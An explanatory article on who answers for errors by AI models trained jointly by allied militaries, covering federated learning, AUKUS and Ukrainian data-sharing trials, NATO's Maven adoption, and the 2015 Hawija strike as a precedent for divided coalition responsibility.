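# Who answers for the behaviour of an AI model trained jointly by allied militaries

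## How several armed forces can train one model

A jointly trained military model is software, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, whose behaviour comes from data or computing supplied by several states' armed forces. Those states are its partners, and what each supplies is its contribution. Partners have reason to combine their efforts because they see different things. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a peacekeeping operation in which US and UK forces hold adjacent regions and so collect different data on the same conflict. A model trained on both collections should cope with more situations than a model trained on one.

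When a jointly trained model makes a mistake that kills people, perhaps only one of the states that helped make it fired the weapon. Working out who answers for the mistake requires first knowing how the model was made.

### Data, labels and weights

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. For a vehicle recogniser, they might be many thousands of aerial photographs. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "troop carrier" or "bus", and a person usually supplies it. Barclay and colleagues describe a system for spotting congestion on London roads. Its developers collected stills from traffic cameras and added cropped or flipped copies of some to enlarge the set. Human annotators then marked each image as congested or not. Somebody had to decide what counted as congested, and the model learned that decision through the labels. A vehicle recogniser would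 likewise learn somebody's decision about whether a bus carrying soldiers is a military vehicle.

The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an image into an answer. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on military uses of machine learning, describes training as a loop. The model makes a prediction, a formula called a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Nobody writes a rule for recognising buses, and the ability is spread across the weights, so an investigator cannot open the file and find the faulty line.

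Retraining runs the same loop again, starting from the weights of an existing model and usually with newer data, such as images of a new vehicle type or from a different camera. It can alter any of the weights, so the new version may recognise buses less reliably than the old one, even if nobody meant to change that.

### Pooling data or exchanging models

Much of the early thinking about coalitions came out of DAIS ITA, a basic research programme that ran from 2016 to 2021. It joined the US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory with a consortium of universities and companies led by IBM. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, a 2019 paper by Verma, Calo and colleagues in the programme, divides a model's working life into learning, inferring (drawing a conclusion from new input) and acting on the conclusion. Partners can cooperate in any of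 these phases without cooperating in the others. For example, two states may train a model together and then use it in separate operations, on different inputs, with different results.

Verma and colleagues describe two ways to handle the learning phase. In data sharing mode, every partner sends its training data to one partner with enough computing power, which trains a single model on all of it. In their example, the United States, the United Kingdom and a fictional state called Kish use American computers. Because the training partner sees all the data, it can convert file formats, bring everyone's labels into one common list, and reject data that fall below a set standard. Skewed collections are also less of a problem, because one partner's data can fill gaps in another's.

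Armed forces often cannot or will not work like this. Barclay and colleagues mention slow satellite links, which are impractical for sending large volumes of imagery, and the need for secrecy. A very sharp photograph reveals how good the camera was and may also reveal where it was.

In model sharing mode, each partner trains a model at home and sends it instead of its data collection. One partner, the aggregating state, runs a fusion server that combines the models into one. It sees at most a small sample of the others' images. The arrangement is meant to limit access in this way, but the limit is also its main weakness. Some problems are almost clerical, such as partners using different names for the same thing. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed someone from the financial sector who worried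 that one organisation's "address" would be another's "location". Among armed forces, the same mismatch could affect the names of vehicles. Verma and colleagues note that one partner may store its surveillance video at low resolution and another at high, that a partner may have no examples of some class of object, and that collections differ greatly in size.

Their fusion server handles this remotely. It gathers statistics about each partner's data, then sends back rules for converting formats and renaming labels, along with settings such as the number of training passes. Sometimes it also requests a small sample of the data. The aggregating state therefore influences how its partners prepare their data and train, as well as combining their contributions. One wrong renaming rule, such as one that changes "bus" to "troop transport", would spoil a contribution whose original labels were correct.

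*One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing*, from the same DAIS ITA programme, describes a variant further removed from the original images. Each partner can send the server a description of how its data are distributed, and the server generates artificial examples from it and trains on those. Partners then don't need to be online at the same time, which helps when the network is bad. The programme demonstrated this only in a laboratory. Anyone trying to trace an error in such a model back to a photograph would find that the server had trained on generated images.

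### One round of federated learning

The usual form of model sharing is federated learning, in which partners keep their data at home and send only updates. An update is the change to the model's weights that one partner computes from its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, whose owners' photographs and messages were too private or too bulky to upload. Kuo and colleagues stress that a network of organisations differs from a network of phones. It has far fewer members, each with its own lawyers, and they tend to join because their own datasets are small. A military coalition is a network of organisations. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*,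 sketch how allied nations could train a language model by the same method.

A hypothetical example makes the cycle easier to follow. States A, B and C are allies who want a vehicle recogniser. A holds 60 per cent of the training images, B holds 30 per cent and C holds 10 per cent. A also runs the server. One round goes like this:

1. A's server sends the current model to the training centres of all three states.
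2. Each state trains that model on its own images for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each state sends its new weights back to the server. Sending the update alone would do equally well, since the server knows the starting point.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

The averaging step, which McMahan and colleagues call federated averaging, follows this formula:

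$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of partners, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that partner $k$ holds, $n$ is the total across all partners, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that partner $k$ sends back in the round. Each partner's weights count in proportion to its share of the data. For the three allies:

$$w_{new} = 0.6\,w_A + 0.3\,w_B + 0.1\,w_C$$

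These fractions do not measure influence or blame, because the formula fixes how much each update counts but does not limit how large an update can be. Suppose one weight stands at 0.50 when the round begins. Training in A moves it to 0.52, training in B moves it to 0.47, and training in C, whose images are unlike the others, moves it to 0.90. The average is 0.312 + 0.141 + 0.090 = 0.543, a rise of 0.043. A's update raised the weight by 0.012, B's lowered it by 0.009, and C's raised it by 0.040. C therefore accounted for nearly all of the change with a tenth of the data. A also cannot count images that never leave C's territory, so it has to rely on C's own count for the 10 per cent.

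Averaging works only if all the models start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. When the two models had started from different random weights, averaging them gave a bad model. When they had started from the same random weights, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Allies therefore have to keep strict track of versions, since a partner that trained from last month's model by mistake could damage the result even if its data were good.

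Vasankari describes later methods that weight partners by the accuracy of their models, or by how far their models' parameters are from the shared model's, instead of by the quantity of their data. Barclay and colleagues point out that a coalition may change its rules for combining models, and that even the order in which the models are combined can affect the outcome. They want the coalition to record the algorithm, the weighting and the order every time. This record is part of the model's provenance, the history of where its data, updates and versions came from and who handled them.

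Federated learning as Google conceived it does not produce this record. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and noted that the averaging does not require knowing who sent each update. This protects phone owners, but it would leave an alliance without the evidence it needed to investigate a deadly error.

The privacy is incomplete in any case. Vasankari warns that an adversary can sometimes reconstruct sensitive information from the weights that partners exchange, and McMahan and colleagues concede that participants still have to place some trust in the server. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations, and found that every deployment relied on a single trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the group. The members also signed contracts, which gave them legal recourse if somebody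 misbehaved but no added technical defence against an attack. The interviewees came from fields such as health care and finance, so the finding may not apply to defence ministries. But State A is in the same position, since it coordinates the others' work and contributes more data than both of them together.

### Retraining a model received from an ally

Partners can also work without a server. A trains a model and gives it to C, which trains it further on its own images before using it. This is probably the simplest arrangement to agree on, because C does not have to show A anything or wait for anyone.

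The best comparison of the possible arrangements comes from medicine. In *Federated learning in medicine* (2020), Sheller, Edwards and colleagues used brain scans from ten institutions to train models that outline tumours. They scored each model by how well its outline overlapped with an expert's, with 1 being a perfect match.

| How the institutions trained | Average score on validation scans from all ten |
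|---|---|
| All data pooled in one place | 0.862 |
| Federated learning | 0.857 |
| Model passed round repeatedly | 0.824 to 0.853, depending on how they chose the final version |
| Model passed once from each institution to the next, smallest collection first | 0.825 |
| Institution with the most data, alone | 0.824 |
| Average of single institutions, each alone | 0.733 |

Keeping the data at each institution reduced accuracy very little, although federated learning needed more than twice as many training passes as pooling. The lower rows are more relevant to a model that passes from one institution to another. When the institutions passed the model along once, ending with the largest collection, its final score was almost exactly what the largest institution had achieved alone. On this measure, training at the other nine had almost no lasting effect. Sheller and colleagues attribute this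 to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model becomes heavily biased towards its most recent training data.

A vehicle recogniser may forget more or less than a model trained on tumour images, depending on how long C trains it and on what. If C retrains A's model on photographs that contain few buses, the model may lose its ability to recognise them. A could then truthfully say that the model could recognise buses when A supplied it. Equally, a flaw from A could survive C's retraining unnoticed.

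### One strike and three questions

Suppose A, B and C have trained their recogniser by federated learning. A's server sends out a new version, which C installs. The model labels a civilian bus as a troop carrier, and C's forces strike it. C is the deploying state, the partner whose forces use the model in an operation.

That label could have many different causes. B's annotators may have marked buses as troop carriers because soldiers had requisitioned them in B's sector. A's renaming rules may have merged two categories. C's own small collection may have shifted the weights in a bad direction, as in the arithmetic above. Or every contribution may have been sound, but the dust and the angle of the light made this bus look unlike anything in the contributors' data. It is also possible that the new version assigned the label low confidence and C's crew went ahead anyway.

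Which state is responsible is a legal question that depends on what each state did, what it knew and what it owed to others. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating conduct as the act of a particular state. C may well be responsible for the strike even if the error began with B's annotators, and a ruling against C would not by itself establish anything about the labels.

Provenance records show where each part of a model came from. Good records would show that B sent an update in a given round, computed from a given set of images, but not that this update made the model mistake the bus for a troop carrier. Finding which contribution caused a behaviour is a separate technical task, called tracing, that requires experiments as well as records.

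C could also have asked for evidence that the model works before installing it. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a model behaves as required, and it is largely independent of the paperwork. A model with an immaculate history might fail the same tests with buses in them that a model of unknown origin passes.

The allies' choice of training method also affects what an investigator can do afterwards. If they had pooled their data, A could look through B's photographs for mislabelled buses. Under federated learning, only B can do that, and A can examine B's update only if the server kept it. If C had retrained a model received from A, C could run both versions on the image of the bus to see whether its retraining had introduced the mistake. C can also compare the old and new versions of the federated model, but if the old one gets the bus right, C learns only that the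 latest round introduced the mistake, and all three states took part in that round.

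## What allied forces have tried so far

No public account describes allied armed forces running training rounds quite like those of A, B and C. Governments have described three arrangements, which differ in who could have caused a fault. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have retrained models together, so any of them might have caused a fault. Ukraine lets outside companies train their own models on its battlefield images, so one country supplies the examples and another makes the model. NATO's commands use a system the alliance bought from an American company, and a member's officers may rely on it even if their country contributed nothing to its models.

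### Retraining together under AUKUS

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, plans to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second strand, Pillar II, covers other military technology, including AI. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which had also taken part in DAIS ITA, ran the partnership's first AI trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon airfield in Wiltshire. Drones and other machines from the three countries worked together as a swarm to detect and track military targets.

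The U.S. Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* reports that the three countries retrained models together while the drones were in flight and exchanged models with each other, both for the first time. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) added that the partners used the exchanged models on their drones and that the retraining took place "at the edge", which normally means on or near the aircraft rather than in a distant data centre.

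Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* reports that over 70 military personnel, civilian officials and contractors took part. The machines included British Ghost drones, Australian CT220 drones, Challenger 2 tanks, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and OT-90 infantry fighting vehicles from the former Eastern Bloc. Mixed teams from the three countries developed the models, tested them and operated the drones. They also updated the models to recognise new targets, shared the new versions, and retrained them for different missions.

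A drone could take off with one version of a model and land with another, so anyone investigating a mistake would have to find out which version was running when it happened. The teams would also have had reason to recheck the old targets every time they added a new one.

The announcements leave out most of what such an investigator would need. They do not identify whose images trained the models, who labelled those images, or how soon drones used a new version. They also leave unclear whether the teams averaged separately trained models, as in federated learning, or pooled their images. The UK Ministry of Defence spoke of sharing AI "and the underpinning data to enable it", which suggests the teams pooled at least some of the data.

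Breaking Defense reports that the teams carried out test and evaluation together, and the three governments have good reason to hide what a target recogniser misses. But the public cannot tell whether Australia, for example, could have rejected a version that British engineers had just retrained.

A later trial at Project Convergence, an annual exercise hosted by the United States, came closer to the use of force. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (August 2024), several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a human operator could use them to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. An "AUKUS AI team" retrained the models and installed them on the drones.

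If engineers from three countries work in one team on the same model, it may be hard to separate the Australian, British and American contributions. Even one country's share may come from several organisations. The UK government listed seven American government bodies among the participants, alongside Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and five companies that supported Dstl. Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led the British side of the AUKUS working group on AI, expected that one nation's personnel would in future rely on capabilities developed across all three. On responsibility, the UK government promised only "context-appropriate meaningful human control".

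### An Australian aircraft with a shared model

Australia has published more about who did what in a 2025 case. During Exercise Talisman Sabre, a Royal Australian Air Force P-8A Poseidon, a maritime patrol aircraft, carried AI for the first time. The models analyse signals from sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), the three AUKUS countries pooled resources to develop the models, and a branch of the Royal Australian Navy led the final, accelerated stage of the work. Australia therefore both deployed the models and led at least part of their development. In the vehicle example, by contrast, C relies on a model that A's server put together when it fires.

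The partners tried the models during a US Navy exercise, Black Widow, in March 2025. Michael Moore, who led the project for Australia, said they had also tested new versions against each other. These comparisons can show which version is best, but not whether it is good enough for a real submarine hunt. The department published no error rates.

Wing Commander Kate Conroy, responsible-AI lead at the air force's Jericho Disruptive Innovation, called the system "a helper, not a decider" and said the aircraft's operators were always in control. That makes it fairly clear who acts on the model's output, but less clear how well a crew could catch a wrong answer. The Australian project's military lead said the models are meant to let crews locate and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone, so a crew that stopped to check every classification would lose some of that speed.

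An ally can also affect the result through the data it supplies during a flight. The Australian Department of Defence reports that the models analyse data from the AUKUS nations' sonobuoys, so a faulty signal from a partner's sonobuoy could cause even a well-trained model to go wrong. An investigator would have to examine the live input as well as the training data.

In other AUKUS trials the partners have shared control or information, but the published descriptions do not mention training AI models. In October 2024 operators in the United States remotely controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, so one country's operator can steer a drone that another country owns. At Talisman Sabre in 2025 the partners simulated strikes against an amphibious landing, using AI on air, land and sea platforms.

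At the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, allied forces flew uncrewed aircraft and passed mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. Verma and colleagues would call this cooperation in the inferring phase. Going by the department's description, nobody retrained a model there. Upavon and Project Convergence are earlier but clearer examples of joint training.

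In its overview of the trials, the department adds that the partners develop these technologies in line with their "respective" international legal obligations. The word implies that each country is bound by its own commitments, but it does not settle what happens when one country's obligations are stricter than those of the ally whose model it is using.

### Federated learning in NATO's accelerator

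Federated learning has reached NATO mostly through small companies. The alliance's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) selects start-ups whose technology might have military uses. One of them is Scaleout, a spin-off from Uppsala University in Sweden. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that the company's DIANA project, FEDAIR, investigates federated learning across networks of drones and sensors.

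Scaleout has since announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French company that DIANA chose separately in the same year. AI Verse generates labelled artificial images of battlefields. The companies propose to train a first model on these images, then let it improve at each site without moving the real footage. AI Verse claims that its images imitate a sensor's heat signatures, lens distortion and motion blur closely enough for models to work on real cameras, and that defence organisations operating in Ukraine use or test them. The article contains no figures for checking these claims.

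Nobody in this account has combined updates from different states, which is the main gap for an alliance. A network of drones can belong entirely to one army, which would not need files that an ally keeps closed to investigate a failure of the model. AI Verse's artificial images would add another contributor, since a fault might begin with its picture of a vehicle before any partner had trained on a photograph.

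### Ukraine's images and other countries' models

Ukraine has recordings from a current war that its allies cannot collect for themselves. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, estimates the stock at more than two million hours of drone footage, growing by over five terabytes a day. The government has built two platforms where companies can train models with such material.

The Brave1 Dataroom came first, in January 2026. It is named after Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, and runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that only Ukrainian companies could use it, mainly because the data were so sensitive. That article and *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, both describe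 Ukrainian companies training their own models on a platform that Palantir helped to build, although the article's headline could suggest that Palantir trains them.

Foreign companies go to the other platform, Avengers Labs. Most of its images come from DELTA, the Ukrainian armed forces' battle management system. The main differences are these:

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
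| Builders | Two Ukrainian ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir | Ukraine's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, the team behind DELTA |
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones | More than 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones |
| Who may train models | Ukrainian companies that pass a security check | Approved Ukrainian and foreign companies |
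| Reported users | Over 100 Ukrainian companies by June 2026 | Over 30 Ukrainian companies by September 2026, with up to 12 British ones to follow |

The five million labelled frames are a small part of the footage. If all of them came from the two million hours that Ritters describes, annotators have labelled about one frame for every 24 minutes. Someone in Ukraine chose those frames and decided what to call the objects in them, so a foreign company that trains a model on them inherits both decisions.

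The rules for admission mostly concern the companies. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a summary by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists several requirements for applicants, who must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be under no sanctions, and stay out of occupied territory. The summary does not mention tests for the models that companies produce, but the full terms are in a cabinet resolution of March 2026, so the ministry may well require them.

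The ministry does publish one performance figure. A detection system trained on the Avengers images, which handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. This figure does not measure false alarms. If 100 enemy vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones passed in front of the cameras, a system that found 70 of the enemy vehicles would match the figure whether it wrongly marked two civilian vehicles as targets or two hundred.

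False alarms matter more in some uses than in others. The ministry describes one use in which an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself only at the end. In another, an uncrewed system enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts according to its mission settings. In that second case, a person might not look at the bus before the system acted.

### What Britain received

Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would open battlefield data to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Ritters described an online portal with direct access for allied governments and companies, but Ukraine's prime minister, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, said that companies could train models without direct access to sensitive databases. The terms Britain later accepted are closer to the prime minister's version.

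Britain's access began with a UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*|

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. They promised to work on "co-developed models, secure data and compute pathways, and joint assurance", while respecting each side's sovereignty over its own data. They did not define joint assurance, which could mean that both countries test every model or only that they agree on how to test. The declaration creates no legally binding obligations, and they left the details to later arrangements.

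Those details began to appear on 25 September. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine anonymises the images and releases them after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* adds that nobody may transfer data out of the system.

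These terms protect Ukraine's soldiers, and they also mean that Ukraine holds the evidence. If a British model trained there later mistook a bus for a troop carrier, British investigators would need Ukraine's help to search the training images for mislabelled buses. The published terms do not cover the trained model. Companies presumably take the weights home, since they would gain little from a model they had to leave behind, but neither government has said so in its announcements.

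A model may also be used in conditions very unlike those at the front. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) described a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The system will first be used at a British defence site, to guard against protesters and hostile intelligence gathering. Britain would then be responsible for choosing to use it in a setting that the Ukrainian data may not represent, and Ukraine could reasonably object to being blamed if it performed poorly.

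In April, Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany similar to its one with Britain (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). For now, data flow mainly from Ukraine to its partners, and British universities and companies offer expertise in return. If Ukraine and Britain develop models together, as they intend, their arrangement will come to resemble AUKUS.

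### One American system for NATO

NATO's largest step has been to adopt a product. In 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Maven gathers information from many sources, analyses it and displays it to commanders. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It also has full security accreditation for classified networks, and the American colonel who directs the project told Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*,

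 through a press release, that this authorised its use in exercises and missions alike.

Accreditation of this kind establishes that a system is secure enough to run on a classified network. It does not establish how often the system's models misidentify a vehicle, and the announcements do not include that information. On the public evidence, member states share the use of one supplier's product. The announcements do not describe them training Maven's models together, or make clear whether anyone retrains those models on members' data.

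CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Coalition Operations* by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn in September 2026. The report uses Maven as its main example and found that NATO had moved unusually fast. NATO Maven received initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation can take 18 months on American networks.

They conclude that the main obstacles to such systems are political or bureaucratic. Allies restrict what they share, follow different technical and cybersecurity standards, and do not fully trust each other or the technology. Staff have used "enormous spreadsheets" to track national caveats, the restrictions that states place on what their own forces may do in a coalition. The authors think software like Maven could help with tracking caveats and with decisions about targets. The same obstacles would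 probably be worse for joint training, because a country that hesitates to show an ally a finished intelligence report has more reason to hesitate over sharing the images behind it.

Dependence on American suppliers is a newer worry. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn report that allied governments face a political backlash over deals with companies such as Palantir, and that recent US government actions against the AI company Anthropic have added to doubts about whether American suppliers are reliable. Some countries now want "sovereign AI" that they control. Without that control, a state that has to explain a strike may need the supplier's cooperation to find out which version of a model was running and what had changed since the last one.

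National models would bring back the problem of conflicting reports, which shared systems are meant to reduce. NATO has principles for the use of AI, but each of its 32 members makes its own policies and rules, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). The article describes a hypothetical case from a NATO official named Lynch, in which two members each train a model on their own imagery, with their own labels and priorities, and send a NATO commander contradictory reports. The commander has to decide which report to use and how far to trust it. Separate models would make it easier to establish afterwards whose model was wrong, but the commander has to decide before then.

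## How coalitions have divided authority, blame and cost

NATO commanders have long led forces that follow different national rules. Lawyers use the term "legal interoperability" for managing these differences so that partners can operate together effectively while each obeys the law that binds it. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, argues that the difficulty has a deeper cause than differences between legal texts. A state may have to answer for some of what a coalition does, so it wants to judge by its own standards whether those acts are lawful. Even two states with identical obligations may therefore be reluctant to rely on each other's decisions about whom to bomb.

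Coalition members rarely have identical legal obligations. The United States has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, which most of its NATO allies had joined when Goddard wrote. More often, states interpret the same rule differently. All accept that forces may attack only military objectives, but the United States counts objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort, including some economic targets that many allies regard as civilian. Officers who agree on the rule may still disagree about whether a particular building qualifies. Some governments also face greater legal risk than others, because the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against its member states and no equivalent court can do so against the United States.

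### Common rules and national caveats

Coalitions deal with some of this in their rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and how units may use force. Goddard describes two extremes. Partners can adopt one set of rules, each as strict as the most cautious partner requires, which is simple but stops the others from doing things they consider lawful. Or each partner can follow its own rules, which leaves the commander unsure how different units will behave.

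Most coalitions settle somewhere in between. NATO's members agree on an operation and its limits by consensus, and a member can then add a national caveat for its own forces. For example, a government might agree to an air campaign but forbid its own pilots to bomb inside towns. It reports the caveat to NATO so the commander knows not to give them those targets. Coalition staffs often keep a matrix of each state's position on questions likely to come up.

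The matrix is never complete. For example, partners may agree to attack members of an armed group without agreeing on how certain a pilot has to be that someone belongs to it. In practice, soldiers have to obey both national and coalition orders.

### The red card

A caveat applies to a whole class of actions. For individual targets, a state can appoint a red card holder, an officer who can refuse a strike on its behalf. The coalition commander decides whether to attack the target, and the red card holder of each state whose aircraft or personnel would take part decides, usually at the same time, whether that state will join. Goddard says the holder needs all the imagery and other intelligence required for an informed decision, and advice from a lawyer who knows the national position.

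Governments insist on this veto partly because they usually remain responsible for their own forces under foreign command. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that the conduct of Dutch troops in Iraq was attributable to the Netherlands, although a British headquarters had operational control of them.

But a red card holder can only judge the information the coalition shows him. A Dutch air strike in Iraq is the best-documented example of what can go wrong, and the closest precedent for using a model shaped by other states' data.

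### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a site in the city of Hawija where the Islamic State group (ISIS) was fitting out armoured vehicles for suicide attacks. The strike set off explosives stored there. According to the Dutch government, at least 70 civilians died. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*, a case summary from an organisation that supports the survivors' lawsuit, puts the number at 85 or more. It also cites US Central Command's count of 400 damaged buildings, including 248 in the nearby residential area.

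The Dutch were flying for a coalition under American operational command. The official inquiry, Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), usually called the Sorgdrager commission after its chair, reconstructed how the Dutch received the target. Coalition members outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) first saw information about possible targets in a working group. Planners there presented Hawija as a daytime attack, probably with heavier bombs. By the end of the meeting they expected perhaps one civilian casualty from a daytime attack and none from one at night.

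The coalition then asked the Netherlands to carry out the strike. Planners had chosen a small precision bomb that only the American and Dutch air forces had, and the Americans may have had supply problems because of their operations in Syria.

The method for estimating civilian harm left out secondary explosions, a serious gap when the target was a bomb factory. Doctrine required the commander to be aware of the danger. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had assessed the risk of such explosions separately, but the commission found no evidence that they had. The two officers authorised to use the Dutch red card thought the minister might have meant them, but both said they had made no such assessment. Central Command told the commission that it consulted specialists only about sensitive targets such as chemical plants, and that strikes on a great many bomb factories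 in Iraq and Afghanistan had never caused an explosion of this size.

The CIA, relying on four human sources, had confirmed that the site was a bomb factory but "noted the potential for collateral damage" because people lived next to it. The Dutch red card holders never saw this warning. The Americans blacked out the passage in the investigation report they sent to The Hague in January 2016. The Dutch ministry first read it after the United States released another version under its freedom of information law.

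Campaigners and journalists called the note a warning and asked whether the Americans had deliberately withheld it. The Sorgdrager commission concluded that they had not. The coalition routinely gave partners targets without the underlying sources, and the American agencies had all accepted this one as a legitimate military target. The note might not have changed the Dutch decision, since it contained no prediction of an explosion that would wreck a neighbourhood.

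More importantly, nobody on the Dutch side was equipped to question what the Americans told them. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms* summarises the findings that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, could not check what the Americans gave them, and had no military lawyer present to advise the red card holder. The Netherlands was partly responsible for this. The Americans' description of a national team at the air operations centre in Qatar included an intelligence officer and a lawyer. Denmark followed this model, but the Netherlands posted neither. Three Dutch ministers nevertheless told parliament in April 2018 that a legal adviser assisted the red card holder.

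The Dutch still depended on the United States for information after the strike. In January 2020 the Dutch minister asked her American counterpart, Mark Esper, for the unclassified investigation reports. He declined because the Netherlands lacked the "appropriate security clearances". The commission spent years on the case and travelled to Iraq twice, but could not establish what had been stored at the site. Witnesses mentioned TNT, the military explosive C4 and two tanker lorries that had arrived shortly before the strike.

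### The missing video

The Netherlands did not publicly admit carrying out the strike until the newspaper *NRC* and the broadcaster NOS reported it in October 2019. The minister at first declined to confirm it, saying that the coalition had agreed to put everyone's safety first. According to the Sorgdrager commission, the coalition had no joint agreement on disclosure. Each state decided what to make public, and Canada disclosed its own strikes.

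Two months after the commission reported in January 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Defence found a video that a Dutch F-16 had recorded the morning after the bombing. The ministry had told the commission that the video had been overwritten. Its *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 13 February, describes the inquiries that followed.

One committee, led by Harm Brouwer, found that the video had been in the mission archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel all along. It saw no sign of deliberate concealment and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation. It also judged that the video had had little operational value, because an American drone had taken much sharper pictures. The Dutch had relied mainly on American images even to see the effects of their own bombs, although their own images had been available to the detachment several days earlier.

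The Sorgdrager commission reopened its investigation and delivered an addendum on 26 January 2026. The defence minister and her senior staff had watched a compilation containing parts of the video on 9 June 2015, six days after the strike. The commission concluded that it must have been clear to them that civilian deaths were extremely likely, and that the minister should have told parliament in confidence. It also confirmed its earlier finding that Dutch intelligence had been structurally inadequate.

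The inquiries disagreed about the Dutch detachment commander, who had ticked "no" for suspected civilian casualties on his report form. The Sorgdrager commission thought he should have reported the suspicion. A separate investigation cleared him, finding that he had telephoned the ministry within hours to say that civilians might have died, and that he had filled in the form as everyone did, listing only established facts. One of the more than 500 such forms from the mission mentioned suspected civilian casualties. If allies reported a shared model's suspected mistakes by the same standard, the partners who could correct it would hear about very few of them.

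### Apologies, money and the court case

Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans apologised on behalf of the cabinet in March 2025 and repeated the apology in Hawija on 15 January 2026. The government considers the strike lawful and denies liability, but it has paid for reconstruction there and plans further community projects.

Many survivors want individual compensation. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported in June that Brekelmans's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, had again refused it. She worried about setting a precedent and distributing the money arbitrarily. Two of the governing parties, D66 and CDA, were open to individual payments. The military coalition had no common scheme because its members had never agreed on how to handle claims, and each dealt with its own.

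Survivors and bereaved relatives have sued the Dutch state in the District Court of The Hague. They argue that the Netherlands took an unacceptable risk and failed to assess the danger to civilians properly. The state replies that it could not have known what would happen. In an interim judgment on 17 January 2024, the court asked the state for information and documents to support that defence.

According to *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the state said that most of the evidence was classified and held by the United States, including the file on the target and the damage estimates for earlier strikes of the same kind. Different judges have to assess the case for secrecy, and the court may have to rule without the full record. The Nuhanovic Foundation lists the case as ongoing, with no date for the next hearing.

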